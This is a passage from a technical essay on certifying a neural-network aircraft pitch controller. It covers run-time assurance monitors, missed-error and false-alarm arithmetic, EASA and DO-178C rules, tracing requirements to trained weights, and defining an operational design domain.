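Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace applied the pattern to an aeroplane that a neural network steered along runways and taxiways. The network used camera images to estimate the aeroplane's sideways distance from the centreline, and three conventional monitors estimated the same distance. The preferred monitor integrated GPS velocity. The second found the painted line with ordinary edge detection and took over if GPS was missing or less accurate. The third integrated accelerations when neither of the others was available.

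The system could issue three commands, NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. It took into account the aeroplane's position and where the aeroplane would stop if it braked, which is a simple form of the Type II test. SLOW shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aeroplane made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and its result could allow the aeroplane to resume after a temporary intervention.

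To provoke errors, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered the aeroplane at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aeroplane safe. The results are qualitative and include no rate of missed errors or false alarms. They show that the mechanism works against a gross error, but they cannot support a figure like 10⁻⁵. The choice of monitors still matters, because bad light can affect both the network and the edge detector, which use camera images, but does not affect GPS.

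*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), from a team that included the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes flight tests of the same pattern. The team used drones to test neural-network controllers with run-time assurance for a spacecraft that inspects another.

A monitor for an aeroplane on a taxiway is much easier to justify than one for an elevator in flight, because the aeroplane on the taxiway can always stop.

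### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose that the learned controller produces a dangerous run of wrong commands once in 10,000 flight hours, and that the monitor misses one such run in 100,000. These figures are invented, like all those for the pitch example. If the misses are independent of the errors, the rate of undetected wrong commands is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

which is the limit for a catastrophic condition. Now suppose that the monitor misses one error in 100, because the conditions that confuse the network often blind the monitor too. The rate becomes

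10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

or a thousand times the limit. The monitor may be just as good as before in all other conditions.

A slightly fuller formula shows how little overlap is needed. Let λ be the rate of the network's errors, m the fraction that the monitor misses in ordinary conditions, and β the fraction of errors with a cause that also disables the monitor. Then

undetected rate = λ × [(1 − β) × m + β]

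With λ = 10⁻⁴, m = 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.01, the result is almost exactly 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from β. Even a β of one in 100,000 would double the original rate. Frozen angle-of-attack vanes are a plausible cause of the network and the monitor failing together. If ice holds the vanes at 4 degrees while the true angle rises to 13, the network receives a false input and the monitor's readings indicate normal flight.

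It is hard to measure β. Testers can inject hundreds of thousands of wrong commands in a simulator and count how many the monitor catches, but randomly injected errors don't reproduce underlying causes, such as an iced vane or a flawed aerodynamic model, that could also affect the monitor. The applicant therefore has to look for shared causes by analysis. Peterson and colleagues ask whether the complex function shares any possible failures with the monitor, which might then fail to act, or with the conventional controller, which might then fail to recover. They also ask whether faults in the complex function could disturb other critical systems.

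Ordinary hardware failures also use up part of the 10⁻⁵ allowance. If the monitor's hardware fails silently once in a million hours and a self-test runs every 10 hours, the monitor is not working for an average of 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the time, which is half the allowance. With a test every 100 hours, that fraction would be five times the allowance.

None of these rates is used to assign levels. Beland lists the habit of linking probabilities to development assurance levels among the problems the committee wanted to correct. An applicant who wants to use the 10⁻⁴ figure for the network must therefore justify it separately.

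### False alarms

The monitor makes 180,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million is a false alarm, it trips

180,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.18 times per hour

or about once in 5.6 hours. Pilots would lose the learned controller on most long-haul flights. Every trip also counts as a loss of the function, and 0.18 is 18,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for that condition. Meeting it would require a false-alarm rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision.

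Tripping only after several alarms in a row would reduce false trips, but by far less than if false alarms were independent. With independent alarms, requiring three would cut the rate from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁸. But a gust or a noisy sensor lasts much longer than one cycle, a fiftieth of a second, so it can cause several false alarms in a row. Each additional cycle also delays the response to a real error.

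A trip could also be made less serious if the switch gave control back once the aeroplane was well inside Type III again, much as the taxiing system resumes after SLOW. A two-second handover that the crew barely notices might be a minor condition, for which the limit is 10⁻³ an hour. But 0.18 an hour exceeds even this limit, and frequent switching jolts the elevator, which the hazard assessment would have to cover.

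### Whether the backup can recover in time

The backup must be able to recover from every state in which it can be handed control. Run-time assurance meets this requirement in principle, because Type II contains only states from which the backup can recover. Engineers must still show that they have drawn the boundary correctly. Peterson and colleagues found that defining the boundaries would take substantial effort. They recommend further research on validating them, including with formal methods, which can sometimes prove that a boundary is safe.

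Time is the greater worry for a control surface with full authority, meaning that the controller can move it through its whole range. Suppose that full elevator changes the angle of attack with an acceleration of 20 degrees per second squared in either direction, ignoring the aeroplane's natural stability. The network suddenly commands full nose-up, and after a delay t the backup applies full nose-down. The angle of attack has by then risen and is still rising, so the total increase is

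½ × aₙ × t² + (aₙ × t)² / (2 × a_b)

where aₙ is the acceleration that the network can cause and a_b the one available to the backup. The table compares a network that can use the whole elevator with one restricted to a quarter of its effect.

| Delay before the backup takes effect | Increase with full authority | Increase with quarter authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.8° | 0.1° |
| 0.5 seconds | 5° | 0.8° |
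| 1 second | 20° | 3.1° |

An aeroplane on approach at 8 degrees, with a limit of 12, has 4 degrees to spare. At full authority, even a half-second delay is too long. That delay includes the time needed to detect the fault, repeat any alarms required for confirmation, switch, and move the actuator.

Limiting the network's authority helps a good deal, as the table shows, but the backup would then have to handle any manoeuvre that needs more elevator than the limit allows. The applicant could also let the network fly only the climb, cruise and descent, where there is height to spare, and leave the landing to the conventional controller. Close to the ground, Type III may disappear, because no backup can recover from a sharp nose-down command a few metres above the runway.

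### What is left for the network to do

A sceptic could reply that the safety case now depends entirely on the conventional part. If the backup can save the aeroplane from any state in which it might take over, it could presumably fly the whole route, and the network adds cost and a new source of errors. Peterson and colleagues themselves tell designers to ask whether there is a compelling reason to include the complex function.

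Cofer accepts this division and treats it as the purpose of the design, with the network responsible for performance and the monitors for safety. A learned pitch controller might fly more smoothly or use less fuel, which are legitimate benefits but not reasons to think the network makes the aeroplane safer.

Run-time assurance saves little assurance work at first. Peterson and colleagues counted activities for the flight controls of a hypothetical electric air taxi, where run-time assurance guarded an automatic landing function. The ordinary process needed 880 software activities and run-time assurance needed 848, a reduction of less than 4%. Both needed 110 activities at aircraft and system level. The larger benefit came with updates, because the manufacturer could change the complex function without verifying the monitor again. In one postulated case, the work fell by up to a factor of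 seven. These figures count activities, which can differ widely in effort. The comparison also assumes that the ordinary process is available, but it is not available for a neural network at level A, so the applicant is choosing between this architecture and no network.

Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. For pitch control they often can, since angle of attack, speed and load factor have known limits and conventional control laws exist. But a wrong command, such as a gentle nose-down command late in the approach, can be dangerous long before the aeroplane reaches any of those limits. To catch it, the monitor would have to compare the network's command with the backup's and trip when they differ too much. Allowing less difference forces the network to imitate the backup more closely, which leaves less reason to include the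 network.

### Does EASA allow the lower level?

EASA's concept paper states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents", which seems to rule out the whole approach. If the restriction covers reduction through the surrounding system, the learned controller inherits level A from the pitch function, and EASA will not accept it.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer read the rule broadly. They write that there is no credit or reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system", and that nobody may assume a lower criticality for it within that system. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so their view reflects how some likely applicants understand EASA.

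Issue 2 supports a narrower reading, because the word "within" limits the rule to items inside a machine-learning constituent, which consists of the trained models and their data processing. An applicant could not use a conventional limiter at C to justify putting the network in the same constituent at D. EASA describes allocating levels down to the constituent as a separate step, for which applicants for airborne systems may use ARP4754B and ARP4761 "with adaptation". Those guidelines include the options for independent members. EASA also lets different constituents in one system hold different levels.

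Elsewhere in the concept paper, EASA suggests monitoring the constituent's output and recovering through "a traditional backup system". It asks that the safety assessment evaluate these functions, with requirements for independence if necessary. It would be odd to recommend a monitor and a backup and assess their independence, but not let the applicant take credit for them. General practice for conventional systems also supports giving this credit. In a comment on a 2016 proposal by EASA, Airbus suggested that the guidance on 25.1309 should say that the agency recognises credit for system architecture.

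The two readings may also be closer than they look. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the machine-learning element needs the full rigour of "its assigned level", and a level assigned under option 1 would satisfy that. Their wording clearly rules out assigning a network a lower level because it is a small part of a big system, but it is much less clear whether it rules out doing so because of an independent monitor.

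The narrow reading is the better one, but an applicant should not rely on it without asking EASA. The agency justifies the rule by its limited experience with machine learning, which also applies to a network behind a monitor. It does not explain what "adaptation" of ARP4754B involves. It also offers the monitor and backup mainly to cover gaps in explainability and learning assurance, and says that such mitigation cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment. An applicant who has used the monitor to lower the network to level C would probably struggle to use it again to excuse missing evidence at that level.

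The choice of boundary matters under either reading. If the applicant includes the network, monitor, switch and backup in the constituent, all four are items within it and must hold level A. The applicant should therefore keep the monitor, switch and backup outside the constituent, as conventional items with their own requirements. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment, so the applicant should also confirm which wording will apply to its project.

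American practice does not settle the matter either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA did not relax its requirements for a small neural network that recommends cruise levels to pilots just because the network was part of a larger piece of software. But that function was already at level D, so nobody needed to use a monitor to argue for a lower level. At NASA, Agogino and colleagues explicitly leave aside how to determine and adjust a component's criticality.

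Even if the authority agrees to level C, the learned controller still needs low-level requirements, which its developers have no obvious way to write.

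## Tracing requirements to a trained network

DO-178C requires developers to link each software requirement to its design, code and tests, and each of these back to a requirement. An engineer can trace a requirement about the aeroplane to a single line of code in a hand-written control law, but only to a whole table of 4,801 numbers in the learned controller.

### The links in a conventional control law

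Suppose the invented aeroplane had a conventional pitch control law that stops the pilot from pulling the nose up too far. The table traces this protection from the system requirement to a test. α is the angle of attack in degrees, and "cmd" is the elevator command, positive for nose-up.

| Step | Example | DO-178C objective | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The pitch function shall keep α at or below 12 | None (ARP4754A applies) | |
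| High-level requirement | When α exceeds 10, the software shall reduce nose-up commands in proportion, reaching zero at 12 | Traceable to system requirements (A-3.6) | A to D |
| Low-level requirement | Multiply a nose-up command by (12 − α)/2, limited to the range 0 to 1 | Traceable to high-level requirements (A-4.6) | A to C |
| Source code | `if (cmd > 0) cmd *= clamp((12 - alpha) / 2, 0, 1);` | Traceable to low-level requirements (table A-5) | A to C |
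| Test | At α = 11, a command of 6 degrees becomes 3 degrees | Program complies with high-level requirements (A-6.1) | A to D |
| | | Program complies with low-level requirements (A-6.3) | A to C |

A high-level requirement describes what the software does at its boundary with the rest of the system, while a low-level requirement is detailed enough that the programmer has nothing left to decide. In larger programs, low-level requirements often form a hierarchy that reflects the structure of the code, according to *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an Electronic Design interview with a certification specialist.

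DO-178C requires developers to trace source code to requirements only at level C and above. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructs the standard's implicit argument level by level. At level D, that argument links high-level requirements to system requirements but doesn't cover low-level requirements, which enter at level C together with source code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) counts only three objectives from tables A-4, A-5 and A-7 that apply at level D. They concern the separation of software of different levels, the correctness of parameter files, and test coverage of high-level requirements. At level D, a team can therefore deliver code without linking any of it to a requirement, as long as the finished program passes its tests.

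At level A, someone other than the developer must check that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, but the developer may check the recorded links between them.

A consultancy's *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023) lists six links that a reviewer should find in both directions. Three connect system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level requirements to low-level requirements, and low-level requirements to source code, as in the table. The others connect requirements to test cases, test cases to the procedures for running them, and procedures to results. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical link as a comment above a function, containing a requirement number that an engineer looks up and types in by hand.

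The designers might also add a derived requirement to average the last five angle-of-attack readings, to keep sensor noise from making the limit fluctuate. At 50 readings a second, the average lags by about 0.04 seconds, so in a pull-up at 10 degrees per second the software would use an angle 0.4 degrees too low. Under objective A-2.5, which applies at level C and above, the designers must report the averaging to the safety engineers, who decide whether 0.4 degrees matters so close to the stall.

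Much more of DO-178C depends on this report to the safety engineers than its single line in a table suggests. Holloway and Graydon point out that the standard's objectives concern whether software meets its requirements, and that correct software is not necessarily safe. We can infer that correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has examined all the requirements, including those that designers added during development.

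### What the links are for

Links in both directions between requirements and code help to show that nothing is missing and nothing unintended is present. If a requirement has no link to any code, someone probably forgot to implement it. Code with no link to any requirement may be unnecessary or, worse, do something that nobody wanted.

Aravantinos and Diehl note that a traceability link only records a claim that the code is justified and is not itself a proper justification. Links are useful because engineers have to think of a justification before they can record it, and because an assessor can see where they failed to do so.

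An applicant who wants to replace these links has no stated standard to match. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting document for reasons why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability should together be sufficient, and found none. They could say only that meeting the objectives is enough because the guidance treats it as enough. The applicant and the authority must therefore work out how much confidence the missing links would have provided.

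### The same links in the learned controller

The system requirement and the high-level requirement in the table can stay as they are. Below them, the software splits into a program and its parameters.

The program is completely traceable. One low-level requirement is to multiply the eight inputs by the table W₁, add the biases b₁ and replace negative results with zero. It traces to a short loop in the code and to a test with a small table, for which an engineer has worked out the correct result by hand. The requirements for the other layers trace to code and tests in the same way, and all of these low-level requirements trace up to a high-level requirement to run the supplied network.

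Any of the 4,801 parameters, however, may contribute to the reduction of nose-up commands above 10 degrees. If the controller has 30 high-level requirements, a table linking requirements to parameters has 30 × 4,801 = 144,030 cells, and the team would have to tick every one. The completed table would show nothing missing and nothing unintended, even if the parameters were random numbers.

Testing can still achieve much of the first purpose. If training failed to produce the reduction, a tester who runs the network at 11 degrees will notice.

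Only the second purpose is lost. For example, one of the 128 hidden units might output zero for every training example and become active only above 13 degrees. Training would never have corrected the weights into or out of this unit, so they would still have their random initial values. In flight, they would start to move the elevator when an error would be especially dangerous. A reviewer of a conventional program would see a branch for angles above 13 degrees and ask which requirement called for it, but in the network this unit's weights look like any other row of numbers.

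Engineers can find and remove a unit that is never active on the training data. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) compares this pruning to removing dead code, and notes that developers can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance. But pruning cannot remove a unit that is useful at 8 degrees but harmful at 13 degrees.

*AFE 87* contains one of the industry's two earliest findings on this gap. It came from a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research consortium at Texas A&M University, and its members included Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Honeywell, NASA and the FAA. *AFE 87* concludes that an applicant may be unable to meet DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements, implementation, integration and verification, mainly because a network's weights and connections can be extracted but do not describe its intended behaviour.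 Without such a description, nobody can trace the network back to its requirements.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the "Statement of Concerns" (AIR6988, or ER-022 in Europe), comes from a joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE. The committee, formed in 2019, reviewed whether existing standards for software, hardware and systems suit machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee to the FAA, summarises the gap. Conventional engineers produce a design that other people can understand and audit, with source code that traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the low-level design is produced by a machine and does not trace directly to functional needs.

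### Four ways to fit a network into DO-178C

**Weights as a parameter data item.** DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for data, such as configuration tables and databases, that changes what a program does without changing its code. It seems natural for the applicant to put the network's 4,801 parameters in such a file, because the parameters then have their own version control and the surrounding code remains conventional.

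The difficulty is in objective A-5.8, which requires the file to be correct and complete. An engineer can check a table of flap limit speeds against the speeds the aeroplane's designers specified. A file of weights has no specified values, so "correct" can only mean that the program behaves correctly when it uses them. DO-178C requires the applicant to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple parameter sets, but the pitch controller's file, though small, is not simple. They consider such verification impossible for large networks that nobody can interpret, so they reject the approach.

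Classifying the weights as parameter data would also create a problem at level D, the one level where the applicant could otherwise have avoided it. Objective A-5.8 applies at that level, but the low-level requirements and their links do not.

**The trained network as a design model.** DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, covers projects in which engineers draw a control law as a diagram of connected blocks and derive the code from it. The diagram takes the place of low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating a trained network the same way. Training takes place at system level, before the software process begins, so the software team receives a finished network. The network's arithmetic is simple enough for a programmer to code from directly, so the network can serve as the low-level requirements. The written requirements used to develop the network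 serve as the high-level requirements.

This approach provides low-level requirements to which the code traces. Under DO-331, engineers can verify a design model partly by simulating it, and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that running the network on test data can likewise count towards most of the corresponding objectives. Engineers would then have to show that the test data are correct and complete. At level D, the approach solves the problem entirely, because none of the objectives for low-level requirements apply. The same is true for a network built into a logic chip, since DO-254 does not require links to low-level requirements at level D.

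At level C, the same gap occurs one step higher, between the network and the high-level requirements. The checklist mentioned above covers whether links to a model have enough "granularity" to meet the requirements for trace data. In a block diagram, the limit on the angle of attack is a labelled block, which an engineer can link to the requirement. The network's 128 hidden units have no labels, so Objective A-4.6, which requires this upward link, remains unmet. A-2.5 also remains unmet, because nobody can identify the derived requirements from the weights.

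Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, met this problem when they developed a level C system that reads airport signs. They justified both objectives by the system's architecture, in which a monitor blocks the output when two dissimilar networks disagree. They found no counterpart to either objective in the 2023 edition of EASA's guidance.

Their solution would not fully work for the pitch controller. A level C system can use two independent level D members, so each of their networks could drop to level D, where the objectives no longer apply. The learned controller cannot go below level C, and the applicant has already used the monitor to bring it down from level A.

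A derived requirement does not need a link to a higher-level requirement. An applicant might therefore declare each of the network's 4,801 parameters a derived requirement, so that the missing links would no longer be a deficiency.

Calling the parameters derived requirements only relabels them, and it fails at the next objective, which requires the team to send derived requirements to the safety engineers. From the five-reading average, the engineers could work out a delay of 0.04 seconds and an error of 0.4 degrees. They can't work out any such effect from a note that the weight from unit 17 to unit 42 is −0.318, even with 4,800 more notes like it. The label is also wrong for most of the parameters, because together they implement the high-level requirements and so aren't additions by a designer. Of the four approaches, this one solves the least of the tracing problem, and it damages the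 exchange with the safety process on which the rest of DO-178C depends.

Low-level requirements are defined as the information that is enough to write the code. Because a training program writes a network's parameters, Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the low-level requirements and the software architecture with the information that is enough for the training program. This consists of the training data, the network's architecture and a "learning configuration", which includes the error measure, the learning rate, the random seeds and the software and hardware versions.

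Linking the data to high-level requirements is difficult. The requirement to keep α at or below 12 applies to every recorded second of flight, so every example would have the same link. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore insert a "domain coverage model", which divides the operating conditions into parts. For the pitch controller, one part might be an approach with full flap in moderate turbulence, with α between 8 and 10. The team links each example to its part and each part to a requirement. If a part has no examples, data are missing, just as a function is missing if a requirement has no code. If too many examples fall into one part, the team should divide it further.

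One option is to link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. A program could compute these links, but a reviewer would learn nothing from them, because nobody can interpret the role of a single unit. The proposed alternative is to record the engineers' decisions. Developers build networks by trial and error, so each version should be linked to its predecessor and to a score that shows the improvement. The record for the pitch controller might show that version 14 replaced version 13 because the average error in the command fell from 0.31 to 0.27 degrees.

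Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the last version and presenting it as the first attempt. Requiring developers to start from an approved simple network and enlarge it in small steps would prevent this, but they worry that the requirement would be too restrictive, since some networks perform well only after several layers are added.

A conference rejected their paper, and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The objection seems right, because a link from an example to a requirement explains why the example is in the training set but doesn't show what the network learned from it, if anything. Redman and colleagues likewise conclude that a training set cannot yet replace a specification, because it may be incomplete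 and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the system will receive.

An applicant would do best to combine the two methods, tracing the code to the network as a design model and the data to the requirements. Careful control of the data and training then connects the network to the data. Neither method makes it possible to find unintended behaviour by tracing, so that search has to rely on tests and proofs that treat the network as a whole.

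### The comparison with gain schedules

An applicant could object that conventional control laws have the same gap. A control law multiplies signals such as pitch rate by constants called gains, and a gain schedule lists these gains for different speeds and flap settings. Engineers often choose the values with a numerical optimiser. No requirement specifies that the pitch-rate gain at 150 knots must be 0.7, yet authorities accept such laws after a clearance analysis, in which engineers show that the aeroplane is stable and responds well throughout its flight envelope. The applicant could argue that the network's 4,801 optimised weights should be treated the same way.

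The objection is a good one, and *AFE 87* partly supports it. Redman and colleagues discuss using machine learning as a design aid to tune the feedback loops of a flight control system. Once the values are fixed, engineers can check them by conventional methods, such as gain and phase margins, which measure how much the loop's gain or lag could grow before the aeroplane became unstable. The project found networks very hard to trace but reported little safety concern about this use. The gap therefore cannot exist simply because an optimiser chose the numbers.

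While the same hidden units stay active, the slope of the learned controller's output with respect to pitch rate acts as a pitch-rate gain. Engineers can compute the slopes for all eight inputs at any flight condition and check the margins there as they would for a conventional control law.

But a gain has a known role before anyone chooses its value, while no group of weights in the network does. Suppose the schedule contains three gains at each of five speeds and four flap settings, or 60 numbers. Engineers put the pitch-rate gain into the law to damp oscillations, and it multiplies only pitch rate. They can therefore link its 20 values as a group to a damping requirement, even though an optimiser picked them.

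A check at one flight condition also tells engineers more about other conditions with the gain schedule than with the network. If the gain is 0.8 at 140 knots and 0.6 at 160, the flight computer interpolates, so the gain stays between 0.6 and 0.8 at every speed in between. Analyzing the 20 conditions in the schedule therefore tells engineers a good deal about the rest of the envelope. In the network, any of the 128 hidden units may switch on or off between two checked conditions, and the slopes may jump. Changing a single weight during retraining can alter commands throughout the envelope, whereas changing one schedule entry affects only nearby speeds and flap settings.

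Since nobody demands a requirement for each gain, it is unreasonable to demand one for each network parameter. But the comparison does not show that a clearance analysis at selected conditions would be enough for a network. To argue that it is, the applicant would have to show how the network's slopes behave everywhere in the ODD.

### Three kinds of specification

The missing links matter more for some networks than for others, depending on what the developers could write down before training.

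Engineers can write the most complete requirements when the network copies a known algorithm. Gariel and colleagues mention networks that approximate the algorithm of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The algorithm can serve as the low-level requirements, and engineers can trace it to the high-level requirements in the ordinary way. Because the algorithm defines a correct output for every input, engineers can look for unintended behaviour by checking whether the network's output differs from the algorithm's by more than a stated amount for any input.

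The ACAS Xu networks are also small enough for mathematical proof. According to Redman and colleagues, the networks that researchers analysed with the verification program Reluplex have five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units. A pitch controller that copied the backup control law would have the same advantage, but the applicant would have to explain why the aeroplane needs a copy.

The learned pitch controller is a harder case. Its developers have no algorithm to copy, but they can state what the aeroplane must do. It must keep α at or below 12 degrees, settle within, say, three seconds after the pilot releases the stick, and not oscillate. These are closed-loop requirements, meaning they apply to the controller and the aeroplane together. Whether a nose-up command of 2 degrees is right depends on how the aeroplane responds and on what the controller commands next.

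Very different controllers can meet the same closed-loop requirements. One might move the elevator gently and another abruptly, and both might settle within three seconds. In a conventional project, the low-level requirements specify which behavior to implement, and a reviewer can read them. In the learned controller, any behavior the requirements leave open is determined by reducing the error on the training examples, with no record of the choice for a reviewer to read. The applicant therefore needs more high-level requirements than a conventional project would, such as a limit on how far the elevator may move for each degree of change in α.

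This makes the quality of the system requirements more important, but DO-178C does not examine it. Holloway and Graydon observe that the standard relies on receiving good requirements, and that a team can follow it faithfully and still produce a correct implementation of bad ones.

Perception is the hardest case because even the high-level requirements are incomplete. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian or a car would be. Gariel and colleagues compare a radar with a camera. Engineers understand the physics of a radar well enough to model every step from the transmitted pulse to the detection of another aircraft, so they can build their analysis up from the parts. A camera image depends on light, weather and background in ways that nobody can practically model, so engineers have to train a network and measure its performance statistically.

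Developers of such systems tend to use the data as the specification. For the airport-sign system, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the data sets as high-level requirements because the data define the behaviour directly. A person then has to review the data sets, which is less reliable than reviewing written requirements. Redman and colleagues cite research in which changes too slight for people to notice caused a network to give wrong answers. Two images that look identical to the reviewer may therefore be different requirements for the network.

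Aravantinos and Diehl, writing about perception, argue that low-level requirements for networks generally cannot exist, because engineers who could break a task down into such requirements could program it by hand and would not need a network. This is convincing for vision, where decades of hand-designed methods did worse than networks, but much less so for pitch control, which engineers have successfully broken down for decades. An applicant who offers a learned pitch controller therefore cannot claim that a detailed specification is impossible, and should expect the authority to ask why the project doesn't use one.

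### What followed the early findings

*AFE 87* recommended that the first networks in service should not learn after certification, and called the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient". It suggested the Overarching Properties as a possible way forward. This FAA initiative would replace detailed objectives with three general ones. The applicant would show that the defined behaviour is what people want (intent), that the implementation matches it (correctness), and that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety (innocuity).

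Innocuity restates the second purpose of tracing without requiring any links. Instead of saying which requirement each hidden unit in the pitch controller serves, the applicant would only have to show that none of the units can do serious harm. Redman and colleagues warn that this changes the form of the argument without making it easier. The applicant would still have to find the unit that becomes active at 13 degrees.

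The joint committee published a taxonomy of terms in December 2024 and has been drafting a new standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), on the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish the standard in June 2026, with worked examples in a separate document.

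The draft presented in 2025 keeps the conventional standards for the system around the machine-learning constituent and applies its own process to the constituent itself. System-level requirements govern the network's performance, data quality and development process. In effect, the committee has chosen to trace requirements to data and training, and to judge the finished network by its performance against stated thresholds.

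The first issue covers only networks that developers train offline on examples with known answers, up to level C. The learned controller would qualify if the authority accepts the monitor and backup as grounds for level C. If its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands in a simulator and receives a reward for good results, they would have to wait for the second issue.

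## Controlling the data and the training

Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular weight in the learned controller, but they can control the training inputs and check the results. EASA calls this learning assurance, meaning planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting machine-learning constituent must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to inputs outside the training data, and remain robust. Requirements still drive the development of the surrounding system, but much of the evidence for the constituent itself concerns whether the data are correct, complete and representative.

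### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and verification up the right. EASA draws a machine-learning project as a W because engineers verify the network twice, first on the development computers and then on the flight computer. The table applies the steps of the W to the learned controller. EASA numbers its objectives in series: DA for planning and requirements, DM for data, LM for learning and IMP for implementation.

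| Step | Work on the learned controller | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the constituent must do, under which conditions, and how good its data must be | DA-02 to DA-07 |
| Data management | Collect, label, clean and divide the recordings | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Learning process management | Choose the network's size, the error measure and the training set-up | LM-01, LM-02 |
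| Training | Adjust the 4,801 parameters and pick the best version | LM series |
| Learning process verification | Run the chosen network on unused data and study its errors | LM series |
| Implementation | Convert the network for the flight computer | IMP series |
| Inference model verification | Repeat the checks on the flight computer | IMP series |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirm that the team used the right data correctly throughout | DM-08 |
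| Requirements verification | Test the constituent as part of the pitch system | Conventional methods |

The W-shaped process came out of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a visual landing guidance system as its example. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft visually. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the updated public version of the second report, the first project defined the process. That project mostly left out the computers on which a network is developed and flown, so the second examined whether a network keeps its performance when it is moved from the development computer to the flight computer.

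EASA wrote its first guidance on machine learning in parallel with the second project, so the process benefited from the experience of a company that was building such products but also had an interest in the outcome. Both example systems worked from images. The process fits a control law less well, as the labels for the pitch controller will show.

### Between ARP4754B and DO-178C

ARP4754B covers the pitch system, and DO-178C covers each piece of software in it. The machine-learning constituent falls between the two. In their presentation of the draft ARP6983, SAE International and EUROCAE describe this constituent as the point where development passes from conventional system and safety processes to a machine-learning process.

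1. Under ARP4754B, the system engineers allocate requirements and a level, here C, to the constituent.
2. Under ARP6983, the machine-learning team defines the ODD, prepares the data, and trains and verifies the network.
3. Under DO-178C, programmers write and test the code that runs the network, along with any conventional code around it.
4. The system engineers integrate the constituent and test it against the requirements they allocated.

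The draft allows the constituent to contain several items, for example one that scales the sensor readings and another that runs the network. It also allows the constituent to be only part of an item, such as a few routines in a larger flight-control program. EASA describes only the first arrangement, so an applicant who prefers the second should raise this early.

In one presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and "error acceptance". They also write that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the program on the flight computer reproduces a network whose errors the applicant has already justified. An auditor can then reject a program that departs from the accepted network, even if it flies better.

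### Defining the operational design domain

EASA distinguishes the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system must work, from the more detailed operational design domain (ODD) of the constituent. Objective DA-03 requires the applicant to list the ODD's parameters and trace them to any corresponding parameters in the OD. The ODD can be narrower than the OD, which limits the network to conditions in which it performs well enough. In exceptional cases, some parameters can have a wider range in the ODD, because training examples from beyond the OD's limits may improve the network's performance near those limits.

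EASA does not prescribe a method for writing an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), adapts a table format from an automotive standard and adds columns for how often each value occurs and which sensor supplies it. A table in this style for the invented pitch controller might look like this.

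| Parameter | Range | Coarse bands | Most common in service | Source | Network input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 110–350 knots | 8 | 250–320 knots | Air data computer | Yes |
| Altitude | 0–40,000 feet | 8 | Above 30,000 feet | Air data computer | Yes |
| Angle of attack | −4 to 12 degrees | 8 | 2–6 degrees | Vanes | Yes |
| Centre of gravity | 16–36% of mean wing chord | 5 | 22–30% | Load sheet | No |
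| Flaps | Four settings | 4 | Retracted | Position sensor | Yes |
| Icing | None, light or moderate | 3 | None | Ice detector | No |

The centre of gravity and icing belong in the table, although the network does not receive them, because they change how the aeroplane responds to the elevator. Werner and colleagues also require the ODD and the data to include parameters that no sensor measures directly. The pitch controller's eight inputs can be identical on two flights that need different commands because one aeroplane is loaded further aft. A monitor that checks only those inputs therefore cannot detect when the centre of gravity has left the ODD.

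### Why completeness is hard

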